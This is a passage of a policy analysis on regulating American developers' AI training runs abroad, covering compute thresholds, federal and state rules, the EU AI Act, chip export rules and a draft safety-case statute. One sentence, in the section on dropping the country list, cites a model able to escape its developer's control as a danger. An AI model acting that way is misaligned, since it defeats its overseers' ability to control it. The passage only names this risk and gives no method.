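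The remaining option is to keep the compute threshold and revise it. LawAI writes that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", and expects laws without it to stop covering their targets by default. The 2024 rule shows that a promise to update is not enough. It requires Treasury to assess the numbers "periodically" in consultation with the Commerce Department but sets no dates, and Treasury left all three unchanged until it proposed to remove them. A training rule could set a yearly deadline and specify what happens if the agency misses it. It could also apply the old number to runs that have already started, much as Treasury said it would not expect to apply new thresholds to past investments.

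It is hard to choose whether to lower or raise the threshold. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to fall sixfold a year, from 10^26 to 7.7 × 10^22 after four years. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $107,000, which a university laboratory could afford, so the duty would spread to the small developers that the threshold was supposed to spare. If the threshold instead rose with the size of the largest developers' runs, it would keep covering only those developers, but models as capable as the ones that needed safety cases a few years earlier would no longer need them.

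A threshold that follows the largest developers seems better for a rule about training. The rule's main purpose would be to make someone look for new dangers before a model exists, and several developers will have already studied a capability by the time it costs $107,000. Cheap copies could still be dangerous, but rules on releasing and using models could deal with them better than requiring a safety case from every laboratory. Even this threshold would have to start below 10^26, going by Anthropic's figures for 2026.

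## Rules on developers' own training runs, 2023 to 2026

In September 2024, while Treasury was finishing its investment rule, the Commerce Department proposed that US persons report their own large training runs. The proposal never took effect, but it came closer to the adapted rule than anything the US government has proposed since. Whether later laws apply depends on a developer's size, where it sells its models, or who uses American chips. In each law, whether a run in Norway or Malaysia is covered depends on a few words of the text.

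### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most capable models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent those companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. It then proposed a permanent version of the survey in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

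The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term the proposal defined in almost the same words as the investment rule's definition of US persons. A covered US person would have had to notify BIS if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The proposal set no condition on where the computers were, so an American developer renting a cluster in Norway would have had to report its run.

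The proposal had no provisions on subsidiaries or executives like those in the investment rule. If the developer trained through a Norwegian subsidiary, the subsidiary would not be a US person, and BIS would have had to argue that the American parent was "conducting" the run. The definition of a US person also included individuals, so an American research director at a French AI company might have had to report her employer's run, with no option of recusal. BIS probably didn't intend that, since it estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them large technology companies.

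The threshold also applied to each training run, not to each model. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, later train it further with another 6 × 10^25, and perhaps never report, although the total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each had to list the runs planned for the next six months. A run scheduled for September would have appeared in the April notice. But if a developer decided on a run on June 1 and started it on June 20, its next notice was not due until July 15. By then, a run of 10^26 operations on the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would have been running for 25 days and would have been nearly finished.

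BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the developer protects it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the finished parameters, and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the developer did about them
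- anything else about the model's safety or reliability, or about risks to national security

A developer with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, close to the 5,700 hours that notices under the investment rule take, but it would have fallen on far fewer companies.

Under the proposal, BIS could ask questions but could not delay or stop a training run. This limit came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to keep American industry able to supply the military and lets the president demand information from companies to study the country's industrial base. BIS argued that the government needs to know which AI models exist and how reliable they are because makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on them.

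The Defense Production Act is a better legal basis for a rule about American developers than the emergency powers behind the investment rule, because it doesn't require a foreign threat. But its power to study an industry supports a questionnaire much more easily than a requirement to write a safety case before training. The penalty for willfully refusing to answer is also weak. The maximum fine is $10,000, so only the possible year in prison would worry a large developer.

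President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, while the reporting rule meant to carry it out was still a proposal. A later president could issue a similar order if Congress keeps renewing the parts of the Defense Production Act that expire.

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures acted while the federal government did not. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

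SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model would together pass the threshold.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

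A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

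The definition does not depend on where training takes place. A San Francisco company that rents a cluster in Malaysia "has trained" a frontier model if its training run there uses enough computing operations.

SB 53 probably covers training runs abroad, though a court might still read a territorial limit into it. Courts in California and Illinois presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless its text clearly says so. This presumption would matter a great deal if SB 53 regulated how developers run data centers or made them wait before starting a run. But SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and send reports, which a San Francisco company does in California even when a report concerns a model it trained abroad.

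SB 53's main weakness as a precedent is that its disclosure duties don't interfere with the training run itself, which is also why they are easy to apply to offshore runs. The law requires no safety case before training, and developers don't have to publish a report on a model until its release. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations don't need even that report, and Kaplan's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that threshold.

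New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Unlike California's law, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was limited by place, covering only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. If the clause survived those amendments, a model trained in Malaysia and sold to New York customers is covered, because it is deployed in the state. A model that the developer keeps for its own use in San Francisco would be outside the law unless part of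 its development happened in New York, though work by a few engineers in a Manhattan office might be enough to meet that condition.

Illinois's SB 315 also targets large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. If its definitions apply to a developer wherever it trains, as California's do, the audits could help check offshore runs, because an auditor with access to the company's accounts could compare its list of training runs with its cloud bills, including those from foreign data centers.

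### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based. Its rules for large models concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, as large language models do. Article 2 covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", regardless of where they trained the models.

The EU's AI Act addresses foreign training in one recital, which concerns copyright. Developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106 applies this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place, so that no one gains an advantage by training where copyright rules are weaker. The same concern motivates the adapted rule, and the EU dealt with it by making compliance a condition of sale.

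The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer that has booked 100,000 chips for a month knows from its plans that the run will pass 10^25 operations, so the notice could be due before the run ends.

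Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". An American developer that trains a model in Malaysia and uses it only to speed up its own research, without offering it to anyone in Europe, would generally have no duties under the act. The act's early notice requirement is useful only for models that developers plan to offer in Europe.

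### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS has also issued a rule about data centers abroad, although its target is Chinese access to American chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. Alibaba and ByteDance did this in south-east Asia.

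The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds a license requirement to § 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so it covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

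"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the limit is about 750 chips. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, in a month they perform

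750 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 operations.

This is less than 1% of 10^26, so the limit is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model in a reasonable time. The limit applies to the customer's capacity, not to the model, and the data center's owner can check it before the customer trains anything.

Several details of the rule guard against evasion. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't stay below the limit by renting 500 chips at each of three linked sites. The rule also applies if a data center begins serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if its current owner had no part in the original export. A data center that already provided such customers with enough computing power to reach the limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

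The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS worries that chips sent there end up in China. An exclusion covers buyers and users if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. The exporter has to report transactions that use the exclusion.

Morrison Foerster says the rule formally rescinds most of the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including an export-control category for unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That category could have let BIS regulate an American developer's transfer of an existing model to a foreign cluster for further training. BIS had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

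### An American developer in Malaysia

If a Californian developer wants to use 100,000 chips in Malaysia for a training run of 10^26 operations, its duties under the new rule depend on who owns the chips.

If the developer's Malaysian subsidiary buys new chips, the exclusion should apply because the subsidiary has an American parent. The exporter reports the sale, and the developer needs no license. If the developer rents from an American cloud company that imports the chips for its own data center, the exclusion should apply to the cloud company.

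If a Malaysian company owns the data center, exporting new chips to it probably requires a license, unless BIS treats the American tenant as the chips' user. But if the chips were already in Malaysia when the rule took effect, renting them probably involves no export or transfer, so nobody would need a license and the developer could start its run the next day.

The developer does not have to tell BIS anything about the model in any of these cases. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as based on where a company has its headquarters and mentions no condition on what the chips will train. BIS learns from a shipment report that an American company is receiving chips in Malaysia. That is a useful lead, because a company that receives 100,000 chips is probably planning a very large training run, but BIS would have to ask the company to find out.

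The exclusion's test for whether a company is American also differs from the investment rule's. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Californian developer qualifies for the exclusion because of its parent, even though it is not a US person. A company registered in Delaware but headquartered in London is a US person, but it would not qualify on its own. A training rule that used both tests would need to specify which one applied to each duty.

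The exclusion makes it easier for American companies than for others to train in these five countries, while the adapted rule would give American companies a duty that others don't have. BIS could combine the two by keeping the exclusion only for companies that report their large training runs, which would give developers a reason to report without a new criminal penalty. But this would cover only new chips in those five countries, and a developer could train in Norway instead.

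### Amodei's outline for legislation

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most detailed proposal for federal law from the head of an AI company in his November 30, 2026 essay calling for speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework Anthropic published that June, had argued that transparency laws like California's were no longer enough. Amodei's essay proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier of AI.

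Several of these proposed duties would apply before or during training, unlike most of the state duties. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main wording. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". The government could block internal training runs as well as releases if they posed an unacceptable risk. After developing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

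None of this wording mentions where the training takes place, and neither does the summary of the five principles in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). The principles set out what companies must do, so a law based on them could easily cover offshore runs. Parekh reports that Amodei intends them for state and non-US laws too. If Malaysia adopted them, its own law would cover a run in a Malaysian data center; otherwise, coverage would depend on the American statute.

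A federal statute that didn't say whether it covers training abroad would be risky, because federal courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless it clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to throw out a securities fraud case about shares bought on a foreign exchange, although some of the alleged deception had taken place in Florida. A developer could make a similar argument about a run in Malaysia that its staff started from California. The government might win by arguing that the company "commenced" training in California, but Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the law that it applies to US persons wherever they train.

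Some of the principles would be easier than others to apply abroad. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could see a run in Malaysia on the same internal systems as one in Texas, without needing Malaysia's permission. The waiting period would also apply wherever a model was trained, because it restricts how the company uses the finished model. Testing by a government agency might be harder if the parameters stayed on a foreign cluster, although developers normally copy them home.

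Liability law already partly covers models trained abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. If a model trained in Malaysia causes harm in Ohio, the victim can sue the American developer in the United States, and the place of training is unlikely to be a good defense. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is not enough on its own.

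### The critics

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the outline is too weak. He supports the assessments, testing and evaluators, but in his group's model, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay AI that fully automates AI research by only about two months. He would prefer a cap on the computation that companies use for AI research. Amodei suggested such a cap in September but now prefers to block models that become too capable without matching improvements in safety.

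An agency can judge a model's capability without knowing where the developer trained it. But a cap on research computation would work only if it covered every cluster a developer used worldwide. Otherwise, a developer that reached its limit in Texas could continue in Malaysia. To enforce the cap, the agency would need usage records from foreign cloud companies, which may not be US persons.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, makes the opposite objection. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the largest companies because their rivals can't afford them. He wrote that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses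 now use.

Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about an earlier draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He had a good point about that draft, because at $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

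The objection is weaker against the November outline, which is about frontier models rather than every custom model. Congress could also copy California's $500 million revenue test, which would spare nearly all start-ups. The drawback is that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note.

Fixed costs would matter more under a law that covered offshore runs. An American start-up that couldn't afford a risk assessment could not avoid the requirement by renting a cluster in Malaysia, while a French competitor training a similar model in the same building would have no duties under American law. The law would therefore need to exempt small American developers.

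## A draft US-person duty for training runs, tested on six cases

No American law yet requires a developer to write a safety case before a large training run. The adapted rule would, and a drafter could take much of its text from the 2024 rule. The adapted rule would also have to cover runs inside the United States, because otherwise a developer could avoid it by training there.

### The run in place of the deal

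The draft can copy the definition of a US person in § 850.229 word for word, but not the definition of a covered transaction, because a developer that trains its own model in Norway makes no deal with a Chinese company. The draft instead covers any training run above a set size that a US person conducts, directly or indirectly, anywhere in the world. A US person conducts a run if it decides to start the run or pays for most of the computing. The words "directly or indirectly" are adapted from § 850.210 and prevent a developer from avoiding the duty by having a contractor start the run in the contractor's name.

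The draft drops the list of countries of concern. The list contains China because the US government feared what the Chinese state would do with certain technologies, but a model that can break into networks or escape its developer's control is just as dangerous if it is trained in Norway. Without the list, the draft also doesn't need the ownership and 50% tests used to decide whether a company is a covered foreign person.

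The list kept the 2024 rule small, and now only the thresholds can do that. In the tests below, a developer would owe notice for runs above 10^25 operations and a safety case for runs above 5 × 10^25. At $2 per chip-hour, runs of those sizes cost about $14 million and $69 million. The agency would reset both thresholds every year. A developer whose corporate group has less than $500 million in annual revenue would owe no notice for runs between the two.

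The draft should keep a version of § 850.501(g), which lets the Treasury secretary except certain deals involving a country that addresses similar risks itself. The draft's version would let a developer rely on a safety case that another government has already accepted, if that government's review is as strict. The 2024 text lets the secretary count measures that a government "may" take in future, but the draft should count only measures already in force.

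### Notice before the run

Investors have until 30 days after the event to give notice, which is too late for a 29-day run, so the draft requires notice at least 60 days before the run starts. The 2024 rule already allows early notice. Under § 850.404(d), an investor that files before completion must update the notice within 30 days of completion if anything material has changed. The draft keeps this duty to update but shortens the deadline to three days.

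The start of a training run needs a definition. Section 850.204 treats a deal as complete on the earliest date any share or right passes to the investor. The draft would similarly start a run on the first day of any computing that counts toward the model's total, so a developer couldn't delay the start by calling the first two weeks a test.

Suppose a developer files for a run of 4 × 10^25 operations and finds that the model is still improving. To go past 5 × 10^25, it would have to stop, save the parameters and wait for the agency to accept a safety case. It would lose no work, but 100,000 idle rented chips cost $4.8 million a day, so developers would file for the larger run whenever they were unsure.

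For runs between the thresholds, the developer sends a risk assessment with the notice and may start after 60 days even if the agency hasn't replied. The assessment describes the planned number of operations, the data center and its owner, who will hold the parameters, the model's expected abilities, and when during training the developer will test for dangerous ones. The certification in § 850.203 can stay as it is.

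### Accepting a safety case

Nobody may start a run above the higher threshold until the agency has accepted a safety case. This is the draft's biggest departure from the 2024 rule, because Treasury chose not to review deals one by one.

But the 2024 rule has one procedure for advance approval, the national interest exemption in § 850.502, and the draft can adapt it. As with an exemption, an official would have to sign each approval and could attach binding conditions. A condition might be to pause the training run at 7 × 10^25 operations and repeat the tests for hacking ability.

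The 2024 text sets no deadline for deciding on an exemption. The draft would make acceptance routine for a good safety case and give the agency 60 days to decide. If the agency misses the deadline, the run should still wait, because otherwise an understaffed agency would end up approving runs it hadn't reviewed. The developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision, so that the agency can't block a run by never answering.

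If 20 companies each planned four such runs a year, the agency would receive 80 safety cases. If each case took one reviewer three months, the agency would need 20 reviewers. That is a small office, but most people able to judge a leading developer's safety case could earn far more working for the developer.

### Subsidiaries, partners, executives and suppliers

The draft copies § 850.302, which requires a US parent to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its controlled foreign entities out of prohibited deals, and applies the same standard to keeping them from starting a training run that lacks an accepted safety case. Treasury's factors for judging a parent's efforts, such as internal controls and audits, work equally well for training. The 2024 rule requires a parent to report these entities' notifiable deals but not their prohibited ones, whereas the draft requires it to give notice of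 all their covered runs, including the largest.

The definition of a parent can also miss companies that Americans own jointly. A US person is generally a parent only if it alone holds more than half of the votes or board power. If two American labs each own half of a Singapore company and neither manages it, the company has no American parent and neither lab has duties for the company's training runs. The 2024 rule uses the combined holdings of all Chinese persons to determine whether a company is Chinese. The draft would combine American holdings in the same way.

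The 2024 rule's coverage of joint ventures needs a similar fix, because it applies only to entering one. HSF Kramer gives the example of an American company that buys into a Qatari company, whose British subsidiary already has a joint venture in Chile with a Chinese AI developer. Because the venture already exists, the purchase may technically fall outside the rule. The draft covers buying into an existing venture, and it applies again each time the American partner contributes money, chips or staff to a training run.

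The draft can keep section 850.303, on knowingly directing, if it changes the recusal provision. Under that provision, an executive who recuses herself must not review, edit or comment on the documents for a deal. If the draft copied this unchanged, a recused American executive at a foreign lab would be barred from commenting on the lab's safety tests. The draft instead lets her do safety work and recommend stopping the run without losing the protection of recusal.

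The clause on suppliers has to be new. The 2024 rule leaves out most procurement contracts, and the COINS Act exempts many of them by statute unless they transfer technology, according to Covington (2025). The draft forbids US cloud companies from hosting a run above the higher threshold if they know it lacks an accepted safety case. "Know" includes having reason to know, and the safe harbor proposed earlier for careful providers applies.

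### Exceptions, records and penalties

Most of the 2024 exceptions are for passive investors and have no use here. Copying section 850.210(b)(2) would be dangerous. It excepts transactions for the official business of the US government by its employees, grantees or contractors. Large AI developers often have government contracts, and a developer could claim that a run for its next commercial model was partly government work. The draft would limit this exception to runs that a federal agency orders and itself reviews for safety.

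Section 850.604 forbids evading the rule's prohibitions. The draft extends this ban to evading the notice duty, so splitting a run to stay below 10^25 operations is itself a violation. The draft also copies § 850.904, under which Treasury can demand complete information under oath about any covered act and subpoena documents.

Under the 2024 rule, the maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Under the draft, it could reach twice the cost of the run's computing. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the same price, so the maximum would be about $278 million.

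Treasury can force an investor to sell a prohibited stake, but a training run can't be reversed. The nearest equivalent is an order not to use, copy or transfer the model's parameters until the agency accepts a safety case. This wouldn't undo the risks of the training itself, but it would remove most of the incentive to break the rule.

### Six cases

Each case below involves the same run of 10^26 operations, which takes 100,000 chips about 29 days.

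| Who trains the model | 2024 rule | Adapted rule | Can the run lawfully go ahead without a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US lab, in a leased Gulf data center | No duty | The lab gives notice and waits for an accepted safety case | No |
| The US lab's wholly owned Singapore subsidiary | No duty | The lab gives notice and takes all reasonable steps to prevent a start without an accepted safety case | No |
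| A foreign joint venture, 40% owned by the US lab | No duty, but a ban on entering the venture if the partner is Chinese | The lab withholds money, chips and staff until there is an accepted safety case | Yes, if the partner replaces them |
| A foreign lab whose chief scientist is a US citizen | No duty | She may not approve the run without an accepted safety case | Yes, if she recuses herself |
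| A foreign lab, on a US company's cloud | No duty | The cloud company asks about the run and refuses to host it without an accepted safety case | Yes, on a non-US cloud |
| A foreign lab with no US money, staff or suppliers | No duty | No duty | Yes |

In the first case, a lab that wants to start on September 1 must file by July 3. Its safety case would have to cover the site as well as the model, including who can enter the building and what happens if the landlord or the host government demands access.

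The Singapore subsidiary barely changes the result. The parent appoints the board and pays the $139 million bill, so it can withhold the money until it sees the accepted safety case. If the subsidiary's chief executive started the run anyway, the parent might avoid a penalty, but only by showing that it had controls and used them.

The joint venture is a harder case because the US lab, with 40% of the votes and no other Americans among the owners, can't stop it from training. The lab can still refuse to help, which will matter a lot if it supplies the engineers or the training methods, and very little if it supplies only money. The draft therefore works best on American partners that contribute expertise. The lab could protect itself with a clause in the original contract that forbids large runs without an accepted safety case. The partner is more likely to agree to this before it has the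 lab's money.

Recusal is much harder for the chief scientist than for a member of an investment committee. An investor can skip the meetings about one Chinese company and still do the rest of the job, but planning large runs is most of what a chief scientist does. She is covered because she has executive responsibilities. An American engineer at the same lab with no authority over decisions would have no duty.

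The foreign lab on an American cloud could itself submit a safety case to the US agency. But while Section 850.801 keeps filings from the public, it lets Treasury share them with Congress, other US agencies and allied governments, and a French lab may not want its training methods shared that widely. It would be more willing to use a safety case that France had accepted, if France had a review that the agency recognized. Otherwise it would look for another cloud, and Richardson and colleagues' data suggest that non-US operators account for about half of the investment in data centers abroad.

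The last group also includes any lab that bought its Nvidia chips outright, because the draft puts no duty on chipmakers, which can't know what a buyer will train years later. DeepSeek would have had no duties under either rule.

### What IEEPA could support

The 2024 rule rests on IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out the law's conditions. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States, and can then act on property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

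A US lab in a leased Gulf data center usually meets the property condition, because a foreign company owns the building. The condition on the source of the threat is harder to meet, because the danger comes from the American lab's own model. A president could point to foreign spies who might steal the parameters from the site. That would be a good reason to require guards and encryption, but not to require a safety case about how the model behaves.

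IEEPA fits better where Americans help a foreign developer, as the chief scientist and the cloud company do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on it for a proposal that would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. So IEEPA would support the draft's duties on Americans who help foreign labs more easily than its duties on American labs, which are the main point of the rule.

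IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials, so the president may not use it to regulate their import or export, even indirectly. Section 850.503 writes this limit into the 2024 rule. A developer could argue that the exemption covers sending data and code to Malaysia and copying the parameters home. Two federal courts relied on it in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The government could answer that the duty regulates the computation, not the transfer of files, but there is a real risk that a court would disagree.

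Legal writers disagree about how useful IEEPA is for overseeing AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists it among the promising laws. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considered whether a president could order the vetting of AI models and wrote that IEEPA "can be dismissed fairly easily". Both views could be right if IEEPA can support some kinds of oversight, such as limits on foreign customers, but not a general duty on American developers.

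### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court held on February 20, 2026, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The law lists what a president may do to foreign-linked property, using verbs such as "investigate", "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit". The majority reasoned that none of these verbs includes the power to raise revenue.

A ban on starting a run without a safety case falls within the ordinary meaning of "regulate" and "prohibit", so the holding does not rule it out. The Court described the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a government lawyer would quote that description to defend the ban. The ruling would be directly relevant if the agency tried to use IEEPA to charge developers large fees for reviews.

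Another part of the chief justice's opinion is a bigger threat to the duty. Under it, a president would need clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance, even in an emergency, and the lack of any earlier use of that power would count against him. No president has used IEEPA to license American companies' research. Only three justices joined this part, so it isn't binding, but three others dissented from the result, and the votes in a case about AI are hard to predict.

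The tariffs also show that a rule with a weak legal basis can last for a while. Lower courts ruled against them but paused their own decisions, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A president might accept the risk of losing in court for a temporary rule after a serious AI accident. A permanent rule would need a stronger legal basis, because developers wouldn't build an expensive compliance program around a rule that might disappear within a year.

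### The COINS Act and a new statute

The COINS Act has a firmer legal basis, since Congress wrote it into the Defense Production Act, but it covers investment deals rather than training runs. These deals include share purchases, loans that resemble ownership, joint ventures and similar transactions with companies tied to six named countries. A US lab doesn't make such a deal by training a model in the Gulf.

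HSF Kramer notes that a prohibited or notifiable transaction under the Act must involve a covered foreign person, and no such person takes part in the lab's run. An agency might still be tempted to stretch the Act, because HSF Kramer's summary of the covered transactions ends with any other transaction that the Treasury secretary identifies. Treasury also already reads its powers broadly, since WilmerHale points out that the October 2026 proposal adds biotechnology, a sector the Act doesn't expressly name. But adding a sector still leaves a rule about investment. The Act also expires after seven years and tells Treasury to choose the least burdensome option that works, which would make a new licensing system awkward to defend.

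An older part of the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department relied on in 2024 when it proposed to survey large training runs, could support the notice tier. No law in force clearly supports requiring an American developer to have an accepted safety case. The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar conclusion about licensing in general, writing that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

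In practice, the government has acted without a statute. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model while officials looked into security concerns. Such a request applies wherever the company trains, as the adapted rule would. But a company can refuse, and the government can make a request only if it knows about the run.

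Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to enact the full draft. It has a precedent in Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, which generally forbids Americans to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without government authorization. That duty applies to Americans wherever they are, covers technical work as well as investment, and requires authorization before the activity starts. A new AI statute could combine a similar duty with the definitions in Part 850 and state that it applies to training abroad. Constitutional challenges would mostly concern free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters.

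### Would developers move abroad?

Several commenters told Treasury in 2024 that investment restrictions would push companies out of the United States. Young AI companies can move quickly, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. A developer facing a 60-day wait might register a new parent company in Singapore and call itself foreign.

A company couldn't escape the duty just by changing its registration. Part 850 defines an entity to include a branch, and a US person to include anyone in the United States. The San Francisco office of a Singapore company would therefore still be a US person, as would the executives there who approved the runs, whatever their citizenship. A safety statute could also decide whether a company is American by using the October 2026 proposal's test of where it carries out its main activities.

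A developer could still escape the duty by moving its researchers and managers abroad and then replacing any American executives. But that takes years and loses a company many of its best people, and Redwood Research's argument that a president could block a large lab's departure applies here. These objections are much weaker for a new company whose founders haven't yet chosen a country. A strict American rule would give some of them a reason to start in London.

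### American staff at foreign companies

Rhodium Group reports a concern that outbound rules turn US persons into liabilities, and the same concern applies to training. A foreign lab choosing between an American and a Canadian chief scientist would have a reason to prefer the Canadian, who could approve a run without checking whether the US government had accepted a safety case.

Only people with executive authority have the duty, which limits the damage, and the draft lets them continue safety work after recusal. But the objection holds for the chief scientist, because her recusal doesn't stop the run and may take decisions away from someone who would have insisted on more testing. The draft should narrow this clause to executives of foreign companies that Americans mostly own or that were American within the previous five years. The clause would still cover a lab that moved abroad to avoid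 the rule, but not an American who took a job in Paris.

### Foreign rivals

Rhodium Group also reports a worry that outbound rules put American drug companies at a disadvantage to European ones. AI developers could make the same complaint, since a French or Chinese lab would have no duty to the US government for an identical run.

Writing the safety case is the smaller cost. If ten people earning $500,000 a year work on it for six months, it costs $2.5 million, less than 2% of the computing bill for the run in the six cases. Delay costs much more. At the sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a lab that waits 60 days falls behind by about

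6^(60/365) ≈ 1.34,

so a rival with the same chips could get about a third more out of them. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the rival's gain would be about a fifth. A developer can avoid much of that by writing the safety case while it is still preparing data and running small experiments, and it will always have some such work to do. It can't avoid delays that the agency causes. Mark and Scher argue that an agency regulating AI must be fast, and this objection would become a good one if reviews regularly took six months.

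Agreements with other governments would reduce the gap. Rhodium Group expects the US government to press its trading partners to match its investment controls, and the government could also ask them for matching safety reviews. China would be the hardest to persuade. Until other countries adopt similar duties, American developers would carry a burden that their rivals don't, and a statute should state this and keep the review short.

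### Inspecting a foreign site

Investors complained to Treasury that they couldn't verify much of the information they had to collect about companies in China. An agency checking a training run in Abu Dhabi would have a similar problem, because its officials can't enter the building without the host country's permission.

An American lab has most of the evidence in the United States, including the training logs, code, test results, cloud bills and usually a copy of the parameters. An agency with the powers in § 850.904 could demand all of these under oath. It could compare the logs with the bills and rerun some of the safety tests on the lab's copy of the model. A run that used $139 million of computing would be hard to keep out of the lab's accounts.

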